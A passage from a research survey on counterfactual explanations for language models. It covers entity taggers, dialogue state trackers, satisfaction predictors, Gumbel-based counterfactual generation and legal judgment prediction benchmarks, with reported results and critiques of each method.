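| CLUENER | 100 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| CLUENER | 300 | 19.4 | 23.4 | 47.0 | 53.0 |

The paper also reports results for 400 and 500 sentences, but BERT's results there are identical for CNER and IDiag, probably because of a copying error. The gains are large for such a simple method. Zeng and colleagues warn against using it with more than about 500 sentences, because the same fragments of context then recur too often.

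None of these sentences is a counterfactual explanation, because the new name has the same type as the old one and the tag is supposed to stay the same. The filter also discards the sentences that would be most useful for explaining the tagger. For example, it discards a sentence when the tagger recognises "papillary adenocarcinoma" but misses "cataract" in the same record, although that failure shows that the name affected the result.

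Zeng and colleagues present the filter as a check on whether a sentence is reasonable. In one example, it accepted Fraser Island as a replacement for Mount Rainier National Park in a sentence about canyons and wildflowers, but rejected Kiyomizu Temple. They point out that temples don't have canyons. But the filter tests only whether the tagger recognises the name, so it may have rejected the temple because the tagger failed to recognise "Kiyomizu Temple" as a name.

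They also measured how much the taggers relied on names and on context by blanking out one or the other. For BERT on IDiag, blanking the context lowered F1 by 4 points and blanking the names lowered it by 76. After training on the new sentences, the relative importance of names rose in most cases. This is surprising because the method shows the tagger each context with many different names. But it also shows the tagger each name in many more sentences, which may have helped it memorize the names.

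### GPT-3.5 as a generator for four tasks

That method can only use replacement names that already occur in the training data. In their study of prompting, Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to suggest new names, and also to write counterfactuals for three other tasks. For each task, they took two datasets and drew small training sets with about 5, 10, 20 or 50 examples per label.

For sentiment, inference and relation extraction (identifying how two named things in a sentence are related), the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to identify the "causal words", those most likely to change the label if replaced, and then rewrite them to fit a different label. For entity recognition, the researchers treated the names as the causal words and asked for replacements of the same type, such as "Google" for "Apple", so the labels stayed the same.

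They then trained two small models, BERT and BART, with and without the new texts. The table shows BERT's results with 10 examples per label, next to GPT-3.5's score when it did the task directly. Scores are accuracy for sentiment and inference and F1 for the others.

| Task | Dataset | GPT-3.5 itself | BERT, originals only | BERT, with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | 96.0 | 66.9 | 84.3 |
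| Sentiment | IMDb | 91.4 | 57.1 | 67.0 |
| Inference | SNLI | 69.6 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Inference | MultiNLI | 69.0 | 32.4 | 44.7 |
| Entities | CoNLL2003 | 70.5 | 56.5 | 62.1 |
| Entities | OntoNotes | 42.9 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| Relations | SemEval | 47.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Relations | TACRED | 20.9 | 17.2 | 15.2 |

Across both small models and all four training sizes, the counterfactuals raised scores by an average of 4.0 points on CoNLL2003 but only 0.8 on OntoNotes, where they sometimes lowered the score. With 10 CoNLL2003 examples, BERT scored 62.1 using these counterfactuals and 58.5 using Zeng and colleagues' method, presumably because GPT-3.5 can supply many more names.

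Counterfactuals tended to help more on tasks that GPT-3.5 itself did well. Li and colleagues report an average gain of about 11 points for sentiment, where GPT-3.5 was about 93% accurate, and a loss of about 4 points for relation extraction on TACRED, where its F1 was about 22. They conclude that a model's skill at a task limits the quality of its counterfactuals. This is plausible for relation extraction but less convincing for entity recognition, because suggesting another company to replace Apple is much easier than tagging a sentence with 18 entity types. GPT-3.5's poor tagging of OntoNotes may therefore not be what limited the gain on that dataset.

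The failures in relation extraction came largely from mistakes about the entities. In a check of 100 counterfactuals, the two main faults were reversing the order of the two entities and writing a relation that didn't fit the pair. In one sentence, GPT-3.5 was supposed to write a new relation between charcoal and painters, but instead related charcoal to the trees it comes from. GPT-3.5 also favoured abstract relations such as "origin", which made the new training data unbalanced. CoCo, a method designed for relation extraction, raised the small models' scores on TACRED by about 1 point on average.

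Changes to the prompt had fairly small effects. Removing the task instructions lowered BERT's average on the entity datasets from 63.0 to 61.1. Replacing the worked example with a nonsensical one, which offered dates as substitutes for "Apple", lowered it only to 62.8. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its choice of words first did not reliably improve results in the other three tasks.

Llama 2 was tested as the generator only on sentiment and inference, where a tenfold increase in size brought no clear improvement. The chat versions, which had extra training to follow instructions, scored 10 to 14 points higher than the plain ones on sentiment. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* later found a clear benefit from size, but it measured how often newer models could flip their own predictions, not how useful the edits were as training data.

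### Explaining a single tag

Most counterfactual work on named entity recognition improves taggers or tests them in bulk, and little of it explains why a tagger gave a particular name a particular type. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues defines counterfactuals for six tasks, which don't include entity recognition, but its definition for relation extraction could be adapted. That definition keeps the two entities and changes the sentence around them until the relation is different. To explain a tag, one would keep the name and change the sentence around it until the type is different.

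For "Jordan signed the treaty", the investigator would first choose the contrast to explain, such as why the tagger labeled "Jordan" a location and not a person. A generator would then write many short edits that leave "Jordan" unchanged. The investigator would run the tagger on each whole edited sentence and keep the edits that satisfy the rule given earlier, separately recording those that removed the tag or moved its boundaries. Repeating the successful edits with other names would show whether the new context works in general or only with a name that can also belong to a person.

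Editors such as MiCE could choose which words to change, but they need a single number to work on, and a tagger produces probabilities for every word. A natural choice is the difference between two log-probabilities for the name being explained:

log p(person | "Jordan") − log p(location | "Jordan")

For a name of several words, one could add up the differences. If a language model writes out the tagged sentence, the calculation must instead use the probability of each entity type at the point where the model labels the name.

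If no edit to the context changes the tag, the tagger may be relying on the name, or the edits may have been too weak. Hiding the name and asking people for its type, as Agarwal and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations. If people confidently answer "person" for the edited sentence and the tagger still outputs "location", it is probably relying on the name.

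## Dialogue

Unlike the edited texts in the tasks so far, a turn in a conversation has to fit the turns before it, and later turns may depend on it. Suppose a user asks for a hotel in the north, the assistant suggests one, and the user books it. If a generator changes "north" to "south" in the first turn, the suggestion no longer fits the request, and the user books a hotel in the wrong part of town. If the model's answer then changes, the cause may be this contradiction rather than the new area.

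Researchers can keep an edited dialogue consistent by changing only the last turn or by revising every later turn to match the edit. They can also discard everything after the edit and have models rewrite the rest, but the new turns may then differ for reasons unrelated to the edit.

An edit can flip the label a model gives a conversation, much as it can for a film review. A model that writes the next reply may word it differently even when the input is unchanged, so researchers have to decide what counts as a different answer.

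### Tracking what the user wants

A booking assistant records the user's request as a dialogue state, a set of slots and their values, such as "north" for the hotel's area and "cheap" for its price. A model called a dialogue state tracker updates the state after each turn. The usual score, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns at which the whole state is right, so a tracker that gets each of five slots right 95% of the time, independently, has a joint accuracy of only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

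In *CoCo*, Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020) wrote new user turns to test trackers trained on MultiWOZ, a large collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. They suspected that the ordinary test was too easy. More than 95% of the hotel names, restaurant names and destinations in the test conversations also occur in the training data, and slots tend to occur in familiar combinations. For example, users rarely give the type of food and the number of people in the same turn, although "I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 8 people" is an ordinary request.

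Their program, CoCo, works in four steps:

1. It takes the slots that the user's turn adds to the record and alters them. It can drop a slot, change a value and add a slot, in that order.
2. A language model trained on the original conversations writes a new turn that expresses the altered slots and follows on from the assistant's last turn.
3. Two filters check the result. One discards turns that leave out a required value. The other, a BERT classifier, discards turns that mention a slot that isn't on the list.
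4. A set of rules updates the record for the whole conversation, which gives the correct answer for the tracker.

The test conversation stops at the new turn, so no later turn can contradict it.

### From "north" to "four stars"

If the user says "I'd like a cheap hotel in the north", CoCo might drop the area and add a star rating, and the language model might write "I'd like a cheap hotel with four stars". The correct record then changes from {price: cheap, area: north} to {price: cheap, stars: 4}.

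If the tracker returns {price: cheap, area: north, stars: 4}, it has recorded the new slot but also added an area that the new turn doesn't mention. The next step is to read the earlier turns. If the assistant had asked "Are you still looking in the north?", the tracker may have treated the question as a fact about the user. If "north" appears nowhere in the conversation, the value must have come from training, perhaps because "cheap" and "north" often occurred together in the training data. Replacing "cheap" with "expensive" would test that guess. If "north" then disappears from the record, this second edit is a counterfactual explanation of the error.

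CoCo tests a tracker's robustness but doesn't explain its errors. It writes each turn without querying the tracker, and it can change several slots and all the wording at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which change caused it. To find the cause, an investigator would have to follow up with smaller edits.

### CoCo's results

Li and colleagues tested three trackers. Rare slot combinations filled with values from outside MultiWOZ caused the largest drop, lowering the joint accuracy of the tracker TRADE from 49.4% to 18.6%. That is close to the minimum possible score of 13.8%, which TRADE earned on the turns CoCo leaves unchanged, those that add nothing to the record. The best tracker, TripPy, fell from 61.3% to 35.5%. Translating turns into German and back, which changes the wording but not the request, lowered accuracy by at most 2 points.

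Three people with a background in language processing judged 100 original turns and the corresponding new ones, and the majority decided.

| Turns | Sounds human | Expresses exactly the listed slots |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 85% |
| CoCo, frequent combinations | 90% | 99% |
| CoCo, any sensible combination | 79% | 98% |
| CoCo, rare combinations | 82% | 96% |

The new turns had more accurate labels than the originals, so bad labels can't explain the drop. But the lowest scores come from CoCo+, a variant that swaps values into the user's original words when no generated turn passes the filters. The judges did not rate those swapped turns.

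Training TripPy on similar edits with different values raised its score on the hardest test from 35.5% to 56.2% and its score on the original test slightly, to 62.6%.

### Swapping values through a whole conversation

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Matters*, kept the later turns consistent by changing a value everywhere it occurs. In one conversation, a user orders a taxi to a Pizza Hut after 17:15. In the new version, the taxi goes to a cinema after 10:00, and the conversation and the record change to match. People then checked the results.

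The researchers varied the share of values that they swapped and measured the joint accuracy of three similar trackers.

| Tracker | No values swapped | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 49.13% | 45.85% | 25.95% | 15.53% |
| MERET | 50.91% | 47.69% | 26.86% | 16.27% |
| LCDSG | 51.03% | 47.77% | 28.19% | 17.59% |

These users make the same kinds of request as before, so the trackers must have depended heavily on familiar values. For example, Cambridge was the departure station in 47% of the original test cases that had one, and in 4% after all the swaps. The F1 score for recognising Cambridge fell from 0.96 to 0.32, even though the name was just as familiar as before, possibly because wrong guesses of "Cambridge" lower the score much more when so few real cases are left.

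Huang and colleagues also examined the two parts of TRADE, one that predicts whether a slot has a value and another that writes the value. The first part's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.8%, while the second's fell from 89.5% to 56.8%. The second part can copy a word from the conversation or produce one from its vocabulary. As the share of swapped values grew, it relied more on its vocabulary, even though it could have copied the right value from the conversation. These results, which come from thousands of swaps and an inspection of the network, show something about how a tracker works but don't explain any single answer.

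### Judging whether the user is satisfied

Companies also want to know when a conversation is going badly. In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict from a conversation whether the user is satisfied with the assistant's latest turn. They had GPT-4 read the conversation and rewrite that turn so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the reverse. Because no turns follow it, the rewrite only has to fit what came before.

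Two people labelled the results, and a third settled disagreements. The rewrite reversed the user's satisfaction in 63.8% of cases for MultiWOZ and 80.3% for SGD, a second collection of task conversations. GPT-4 was better at making a good turn bad than at making a bad turn good. On SGD, it succeeded in 86.2% of attempts to make a satisfied user dissatisfied, but in only 14.5% of attempts to do the reverse. One fault is enough to make a turn bad, but a good turn has to meet the user's request, and the assistant may lack the information to do that.

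The researchers kept only the rewrites that people had confirmed and used them to test four models. BERT and ASAP had been fine-tuned on thousands of labelled conversations, nearly all satisfactory. Zephyr and Mistral are language models with 7 billion parameters each, and their prompts contained only a description of the labels and two examples. The table shows the models' accuracy on MultiWOZ.

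| Model | Original conversations | Rewritten conversations | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.3% | 3.5% | 59.5% |
| ASAP | 95.0% | 4.2% | 59.6% |
| Zephyr | 73.8% | 89.0% | 79.7% |
| Mistral | 80.1% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

BERT's scores are exactly those of a program that always answers "satisfied", the label of 811 of the 851 original conversations and 19 of the 543 rewritten ones. The original test couldn't reveal this. Showing BERT each dissatisfied training example 20 times raised its accuracy on the rewritten conversations to only 12.3%.

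The rewritten set is just as lopsided in the other direction, so a program that always answered "dissatisfied" would beat Zephyr on it. Scoring each original together with its rewrite is fairer. Among conversations where a model got at least one version right, Zephyr got both right 73% of the time and the best version of BERT 4%. Zephyr was evidently responding to the assistant's last turn. But GPT-4 rewrote that turn to change how a person would feel, without seeing any of the four models' predictions, and it could replace the whole turn, so the pairs can't show which words Zephyr responded to.

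### Holding chance fixed

Several researchers who study models that write replies use "counterfactual" in a sense that comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Here the counterfactual is a new output rather than an edited input. It is what the model would have written on this occasion if one cause had been different and everything else, including the results of any random choices, had stayed the same.

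Chance matters because a language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random. If someone edits a turn and the reply changes, the cause may be the edit or just another random pick. A method called the Gumbel-max trick separates the two. Each word k in the vocabulary gets a random number uₖ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and the program picks the word with the highest total:

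next word = argmax (log pₖ + uₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's probability for the word. Over many picks, each word comes up in proportion to its probability. But once the random numbers are fixed, they fully determine which word is picked.

Suppose an assistant has written "The hotel is", and someone then edits the user's earlier request, which changes the probabilities.

| Next word | Probability before | Noise | Total before | Probability after | Total after |
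|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.59 | 0.6 | −0.41 |
| quiet | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| central | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.41 | 0.3 | −1.00 |

The assistant originally wrote "quiet" partly by chance. With the same sampling noise, it would have written "cheap" after the edit. If the edit had lowered the probability of "quiet" to only 0.2 and left "cheap" at 0.5, the assistant would still have written "quiet".

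For a reply that already exists, nobody knows the noise, so it has to be inferred. Pearl's procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: draw noise that would have produced the observed reply.
2. Action: change one cause.
3. Prediction: generate the reply again with the same noise.

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Training for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do the first step by drawing the winning total and then drawing the other totals from the range below it. This takes 0.79 seconds for a batch of 64 replies. They estimate that the more obvious method, drawing noise at random until it produces the right words, would take about 1.45 hours per batch.

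### Counterfactual replies as training data

Zhu and colleagues developed COPT to train a better chatbot. It generates counterfactual replies by changing the model. One model learns to imitate human replies, and COPT infers the noise that would have led that model to write a particular human reply. The chatbot in training then answers the same message using that noise. Another network, which learns to tell human replies from generated ones, scores the answer, and the chatbot learns from the score.

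If the two models had identical probabilities, the chatbot would reproduce the human reply word for word. The replies it generates for training therefore probably stay closer to human ones than replies written with fresh noise, which may be why they scored higher. Crowd workers compared a chatbot trained with COPT to the same kind of chatbot trained normally. They preferred the COPT chatbot's reply in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary chatbot's in 33%, and called the rest a tie. When the other party in one business negotiation complained that the two sides' prices were too far apart, the ordinary chatbot asked what that meant, while the COPT chatbot offered a discount.

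*Counterfactual Data Augmentation via Perspective Transition for Open-Domain Dialogues* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the model the same and changes the topic of the reply. Its method, CAPT, represents the topic by a keyword. For the post "I have a stomachache every day", CAPT can choose "spicy", which leads to advice against spicy food, or "check", which leads to advice to have a check-up. People rated how much three replies to the same post differed in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 2. CAPT scored 1.66, and the best ordinary sampling method scored 1.18.

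Both teams say the noise represents unobserved facts about the situation, such as the user's profile or the speaker's style, but the evidence for this is weak. Ou and colleagues trained a model on CAPT's replies to pick the real reply to a post from ten candidates, and it chose correctly 71.1% of the time. Replacing the inferred noise with fresh noise lowered this to 70.6%, the smallest drop from removing any of the six components they tested. The noise is also tied to word positions in the reply, so if the new reply has an extra word at the start, the numbers inferred for the fifth word apply to a different part of the sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the noise representing a stable speaking style.

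Both methods use counterfactual replies only to train chatbots, which then answer in the usual way. Neither method explains a model's replies.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, use the same calculation to examine models. They ask what a given text would have looked like if a modified version of the model had written it with the same noise. Their texts are not conversations, but the method applies to any text a language model writes.

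The most precise of the modifications tested was meant to change a single fact in GPT-2, the location of the Louvre, from Paris to Rome. The original model continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences, and the modified model then generated each continuation again. A perfectly targeted change would have left nearly all the continuations unchanged, but the typical edit distance was 10% to 15%. For 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome, and other details changed too. In one text, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre to a Pope Hadrian, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108.

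Without fixed noise, one couldn't attribute these differences to the modification, because two runs of the same model would differ as well. Fixing the noise still requires an assumption about how the model picks words. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two ways of picking words can have identical probabilities and yet give different counterfactuals. For example, a program that picks each word with a single random number between 0 and 1 would write "quiet" just as often as the Gumbel method does, but it might not make the same switch to "cheap" after the edit. The researchers chose Gumbel noise partly because it has long been used to study decisions, and no amount of observed text could prove that choice right.

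The calculation could also explain a chatbot's reply. An investigator would infer the random noise that produced the reply, edit one earlier turn and generate the reply again with the same noise. Because many sets of noise could have produced the same reply, the investigator would repeat this many times. The share of new replies that differ from the original would measure how much the original depended on that turn. The experiments in these three studies change the model or the reply's topic, not an earlier turn.

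### What in the prompt caused the reply

Feature attribution explains an existing reply more directly. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan et al., 2021) introduces LERG, which hides parts of the user's message and measures how the probability of each word in a given reply changes. If the reply recommends a quiet hotel, for example, LERG might link "quiet" to the user's remark about sleeping badly. Because LERG keeps the reply fixed, it shows which parts of the message made the reply's words more likely, but not what the chatbot would have written without those parts.

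Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, look for changes to the prompt that remove some property of the output, such as toxicity, negative sentiment or a political slant. A classifier scores each output for the property, which gives the open-ended text something like a label. Because outputs vary, the method explains a summary of many outputs, such as their average score or the share that are toxic.

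In one example, GPT-2 received the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The average sentiment of the stories was negative, but it was positive when "horrible" was removed from the prompt. The word therefore explains the negative average, although some stories were still very negative without it. Someone who needed very negative stories to be rare would have to set a different threshold and might get a different explanation, or none.

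The search has three steps:

1. It generates several outputs for the original prompt and continues only if their combined score is above the threshold.
2. It replaces one word at a time with underscores, generates new outputs and reports each word whose removal brings the score below the threshold.
3. It tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until it has found five explanations or 60 seconds have passed.

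The search tries small combinations of words first and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found, so each reported explanation should be minimal, meaning that no part of it is unnecessary. This takes a lot of computation. For a 12-word prompt and 100 outputs per version, testing single words takes 1,200 outputs, and testing all 66 pairs would take another 6,600.

The study used 100 outputs per version for toxicity, where the bad outputs are rare, and 10 for the other properties. With only ten, a word that makes no difference can be wrongly counted as an explanation. Suppose a headline leads a model to write a right-leaning article 60% of the time, and masking a certain word doesn't change that. There is still about a 17% chance that fewer than five of the ten new articles lean right, which would count as an explanation. If none of the words in a 12-word headline made a difference,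 about two would still be counted by chance. For a headline that produces right-leaning articles 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6% per word.

For toxicity, the search reached its limit of five explanations for every prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, and nearly all the explanations were single words. Perhaps the toxic outputs depended on several words together, so that removing any one of them was enough to prevent toxicity. Some explanations may also have passed by chance, since a prompt that produces toxic text 3% of the time has a 5% chance of producing none in 100 attempts. Generating a fresh set of outputs for each reported explanation would help distinguish these possibilities.

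Goethals and colleagues explain single prompts by removing units of text. They note that these units can be sentences or whole documents, so the method could also remove turns from a conversation. The investigator would have to check that the remaining turns still made sense together.

### Changing the user's intent

Masking shows what happens when part of a conversation is missing. Testing how an assistant responds to a different kind of user turn requires a new turn that fits the same conversation. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called UserIDA to write such turns, given the conversation and one of six intents: start a new task, amend the current one, supply information, correct the assistant, set the assistant's role or style, or accept the answer.

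UserIDA generated two user turns for the same conversation, in which the assistant had outlined a story about a teenager who accidentally causes an earthquake. It generated a request for a new version without earthquakes when instructed to amend the task, and a complaint that the outline didn't fit the user's description when instructed to correct the assistant.

The researchers tested this on conversations in which people had judged all six intents to be possible. UserIDA expressed at least four of the six correctly in 91.7% of these conversations, compared with 22.9% for the best outside model, which was given only instructions and examples. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 48 conversations. The AI judge that labeled each turn's intent had also supplied the rewards during training, so UserIDA may have learned some of the judge's quirks. The judge agreed with experts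 on about 88% of labels.

UserIDA simulates users and doesn't explain anything by itself, but an investigator could give an assistant all six versions, several times each to allow for chance, and compare its replies. If the assistant apologised as often to a user who accepted the outline as to one who complained about it, the apology would have little to do with the complaint.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) do nearly the opposite, keeping the user's final request fixed and varying the conversation that leads to it. They take a problem with a known answer and invent false values for some of its details. A simulated user gives these values first and corrects them later, for example by asking for a restaurant in New York and then changing the location to Brooklyn. The user also reveals some details late and starts with a related task before switching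 to the final one. The last turn always completes the original problem, so the original answer still applies.

After six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems and from 80% to 71% on database queries. The authors say this is because the model struggles to follow new information while discarding the old, much like a tracker that still returns "north". Because the test combines different kinds of change, it can't show which kind caused a given error. In a separate test on the maths problems, accuracy fell as the authors added more changes of any one kind, including late details that replaced nothing, so outdated values can't be the only cause.

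## Court judgments

A counterfactual explains why a legal judgment prediction model predicts a conviction by changing the facts of the case so that the model no longer predicts one. Writing one is harder than editing a film review because the new version has to make sense legally as well as grammatically.

### Why swapping words is not enough

Case texts are long, and BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests models that split the facts of each case into four blocks and combine the results. In a text this long, the same fact may appear in several places. Suppose a record gives the defendant's age as 34 and also mentions his teenage son and his ten years as a lorry driver. Changing "34" to "13" makes the record contradict itself. If the model still predicts a conviction,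 it may have ignored the age or relied on the son and the job.

A defendant may also have done several things that would each justify a conviction. Someone who took two phones on different days would still be guilty of theft if he had been allowed to take one of them.

A small edit may flip a prediction for reasons unrelated to the law. In *Knowledge is Power*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reversed a prediction of Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, with a small substitution that left the meaning essentially unchanged. The tokens that most influenced the model were mainly punctuation marks and function words such as "the", and many of its predictions depended on less than 5% of the text. An editor like MiCE, which blanks out the most influential tokens, would therefore often replace punctuation and function words. Such edits would explain Legal-BERT's predictions quite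 well and give a good reason not to use the model, but they wouldn't show whether it can distinguish theft from robbery.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its legal importance. Moving a defendant's date of birth by a day can put him below the age of criminal responsibility, while changing his name, home town and hobbies usually makes no difference.

### Edits that should change the outcome and edits that should not

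Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, sort edits by whether they change anything of legal importance. Write τ(x) for the edited version of a case x. If the edit changes only irrelevant details, such as the defendant's wealth or the order of the sentences, the model's answer should stay the same:

f(τ(x)) = f(x)

If the edit changes something material, such as the defendant's intent or the amount stolen, the model should give the correct answer for the new facts, y_τ:

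f(τ(x)) = y_τ

The distinction between the prediction and the true label applies here too, but the law determines the true label. An irrelevant edit that flips the prediction is a counterfactual explanation that exposes a cue the model should not be using, like the rating in the film review. If a material edit leaves the prediction unchanged, the model has either missed the new fact or given it too little weight.

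Researchers need to test models with both irrelevant and material edits. A model that predicts a conviction in every case would pass every test with irrelevant edits, and one that changes its prediction whenever the text changes would do well on many tests with material edits.

### How CAIL-MC rewrites the facts

In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built CAIL-MC, a large collection of material edits, from Chinese criminal cases. The model being tested receives the facts and one charge, and outputs whether the facts establish that charge. Each pair contains a case whose facts establish the charge and a rewritten version whose facts don't.

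The rewriting follows a three-stage account of criminal liability. A court asks whether the defendant's conduct meets the definition of the offence, whether something such as self-defence made the conduct lawful, and whether the defendant can be blamed for it, which young children and people with certain mental disorders cannot. An edit changes the answer at only one of these stages. The work has five steps:

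1. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removes wording that reveals the verdict. It also lists facts that the edit must not contradict, such as a stated age or the number of offences.
2. It considers which legal conditions it could change and rates each option from 0 (clearly unreasonable) to 3 (fits the case with a small change). The program tries justifications and lack of blame first. Denying part of the offence is usually easier, so most of the pairs would otherwise be of that type.
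3. DeepSeek rewrites the facts, keeping as much of the case as it can. The prompt bans phrases such as "not guilty" and "does not constitute a crime", which would give away the answer.
4. DeepSeek reviews the result for contradictions, leaked verdicts and legal errors, and can rewrite it twice. If a justification or lack of blame still doesn't work, the program denies part of the offence instead.
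5. Two master's students in criminal law check each pair independently, and a law professor settles their disagreements.

Wang and colleagues started with 20,055 cases. The students reviewed 12,564 pairs and disagreed about 12% of them. After the professor's decisions, 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges remained. Lack of blame accounts for 46.5% of the pairs, denial of part of the offence for 35.7% and justifications for 17.8%. This mix suits a broad test but does not measure how often such defences arise in court.

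### A self-defence pair

The table shows an invented pair for the charge of intentional injury.

| Version | Facts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Li and Zhang argued outside a restaurant. Li picked up a bottle and hit Zhang on the head, fracturing his skull. | Established |
| Edited | Li and Zhang argued outside a restaurant. Zhang drew a knife and tried to stab Li. To stop him, Li picked up a bottle and hit Zhang on the head, fracturing his skull. | Not established |

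The added text has to show that the attack was under way when Li swung the bottle and that he was acting to stop it. If Zhang had pulled the knife a week earlier, the charge would stand. If the original also described Li kicking Zhang as he lay unconscious, the edit would have to account for the kicks too, since they could support the charge by themselves.

Wang and colleagues count two kinds of error over N pairs:

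false-guilty rate = (edited versions that the model calls "established") / N

false-non-guilty rate = (original versions that the model calls "not established") / N

A model that answers "established" for both versions of the bottle case makes a false-guilty error, and one that answers "not established" for both makes a false-non-guilty error. Over many pairs, always answering "established" gives a false-guilty rate of 100% and a false-non-guilty rate of 0%. Either rate alone would be misleading, because a model can lower it just by favouring one answer.

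Before any training on these pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was heavily biased towards guilt, answering "established" for both versions in 624 of the 1,147 pairs Wang and colleagues used for development. Based on the overall mix of pairs, it did this for roughly 90% of those with a justification such as self-defence, just over half of those with a lack of blame and fewer than 40% of those that denied part of the offence. Its answers apparently depended much more on what the defendant did than on why the law might excuse it.

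DeepSeek wrote the edits without seeing Qwen's answers, so a pair explains Qwen only where its answer flips.

### What fine-tuning on the pairs taught the models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and another small model, GLM-4-9B, on 9,181 of the pairs. Both then scored about 99% on 1,150 test pairs made in the same way.

A second test removed evidence instead of adding a defence. It used 270 cases from two other Chinese collections, with four versions of each.

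| Version | What the text contains | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All the facts that support the charge | Established |
| Partial, sufficient | Fewer facts, but still enough | Established |
| Partial, insufficient | Some facts, but nothing to support one necessary condition | Not established |
| Accusation only | One sentence naming the charge | Not established |

The shorter texts leave out reasons to think the defendant guilty, without suggesting that he is innocent. The omission should be enough for an acquittal because courts resolve doubt in the defendant's favour. The "partial, sufficient" version tests whether a model treats any short text as weak evidence.

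The fine-tuned models scored between 49.6% and 51.0%, and a program that always answered "established" would have scored 50%. Training made Qwen worse at this test. Its false-guilty rate rose from 85% to 94% on one collection and from 63% to 96.5% on the other.

Wang and colleagues also removed evidence from the original versions in their own test set, to rule out the change of collection as the cause. The table shows how often Qwen classified the charge as established, with their own method, PROSE, in the last row.

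| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accusation only | Partial facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 100% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| PROSE | 10.3% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

The fine-tuned model convicted every defendant on the accusation alone. It was even slightly more confident with no facts than with all of them.

The likely reason is that every "not established" text in the training pairs contained something DeepSeek had added or altered, such as an attacker with a knife or a defendant who was only a child. A model could score 99% by answering "established" unless it found such a passage. Some must have been easy to spot. For mental incapacity, the prompt included an instruction to mention a forensic psychiatric evaluation, so those words could reveal the label much as "nobody" does in a natural language inference hypothesis. Banning "not guilty"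 removes only the most obvious cue. DeepSeek's writing style is probably a weaker cue, because DeepSeek also cleaned up the original versions.

But the failure doesn't prove that the models learned only superficial cues. A model that had learned the law of self-defence perfectly might do just as badly if its training data included no case that failed for lack of evidence. One could distinguish these possibilities by adding passages that look like a defence but have no legal effect, such as an evaluation that found the defendant fully responsible or a knife attack that ended a week before the bottle fight. A model that acquits in those cases is responding to the type of passage rather than its legal meaning.

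### PROSE

PROSE changes the weights in one layer of the network. For pairs that the model already gets right, it measures how the model's internal vectors differ between the two versions. It uses these differences to calculate how to shift the vectors for the edited cases that the model gets wrong. It then calculates a change to the weights that produces these shifts, with a penalty for disturbing answers that are already correct.

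On the matched test pairs, this gave Qwen a false-guilty rate of 8.4% and a false-non-guilty rate of 8.6%, which is worse than fine-tuning. When evidence was removed, PROSE did much better than fine-tuning, scoring between 67% and 72% on the two outside collections. In those collections, it still judged the charge established in nearly half of the cases with insufficient evidence. Simply shifting the model's threshold towards acquittal, far enough to correct as many false-guilty errors as PROSE did, reversed 17.5% of Qwen's correct convictions, compared with 8.5% for PROSE. The method repairs a model but doesn't explain its individual predictions.

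### Scoring any change or only the right one

The edits in *Which Changes Matter?* are shorter and vary more in type. Chen and colleagues made 8,000 pairs of brief criminal cases that average 135 Chinese characters, and asked models to list the articles of the criminal code that apply. In one pair, the edit adds a go-between to a bribery case, gives the bribe a purpose and has the suspect surrender to the police. The correct list then also includes the article on surrender.

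They measure sensitivity to material edits with a change score:

change score = share of material edits for which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

As written, the formula rewards any change of answer, including a wrong one. Suppose an edit adds a threat of violence to a theft case, making it a robbery.

| Answer before | Answer after | Counts as a change | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Robbery | Yes | Yes |
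| Theft | Fraud | Yes | No |
| Robbery | Robbery | No | Yes |

The model in the last row was wrong about the original, so its correct answer on the edited version doesn't count toward the score. An appendix instead describes the score as an average over the edits that should change the answer. Because the two descriptions differ, the reported values of 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.84 for LexGuard, the researchers' own system, are hard to interpret.

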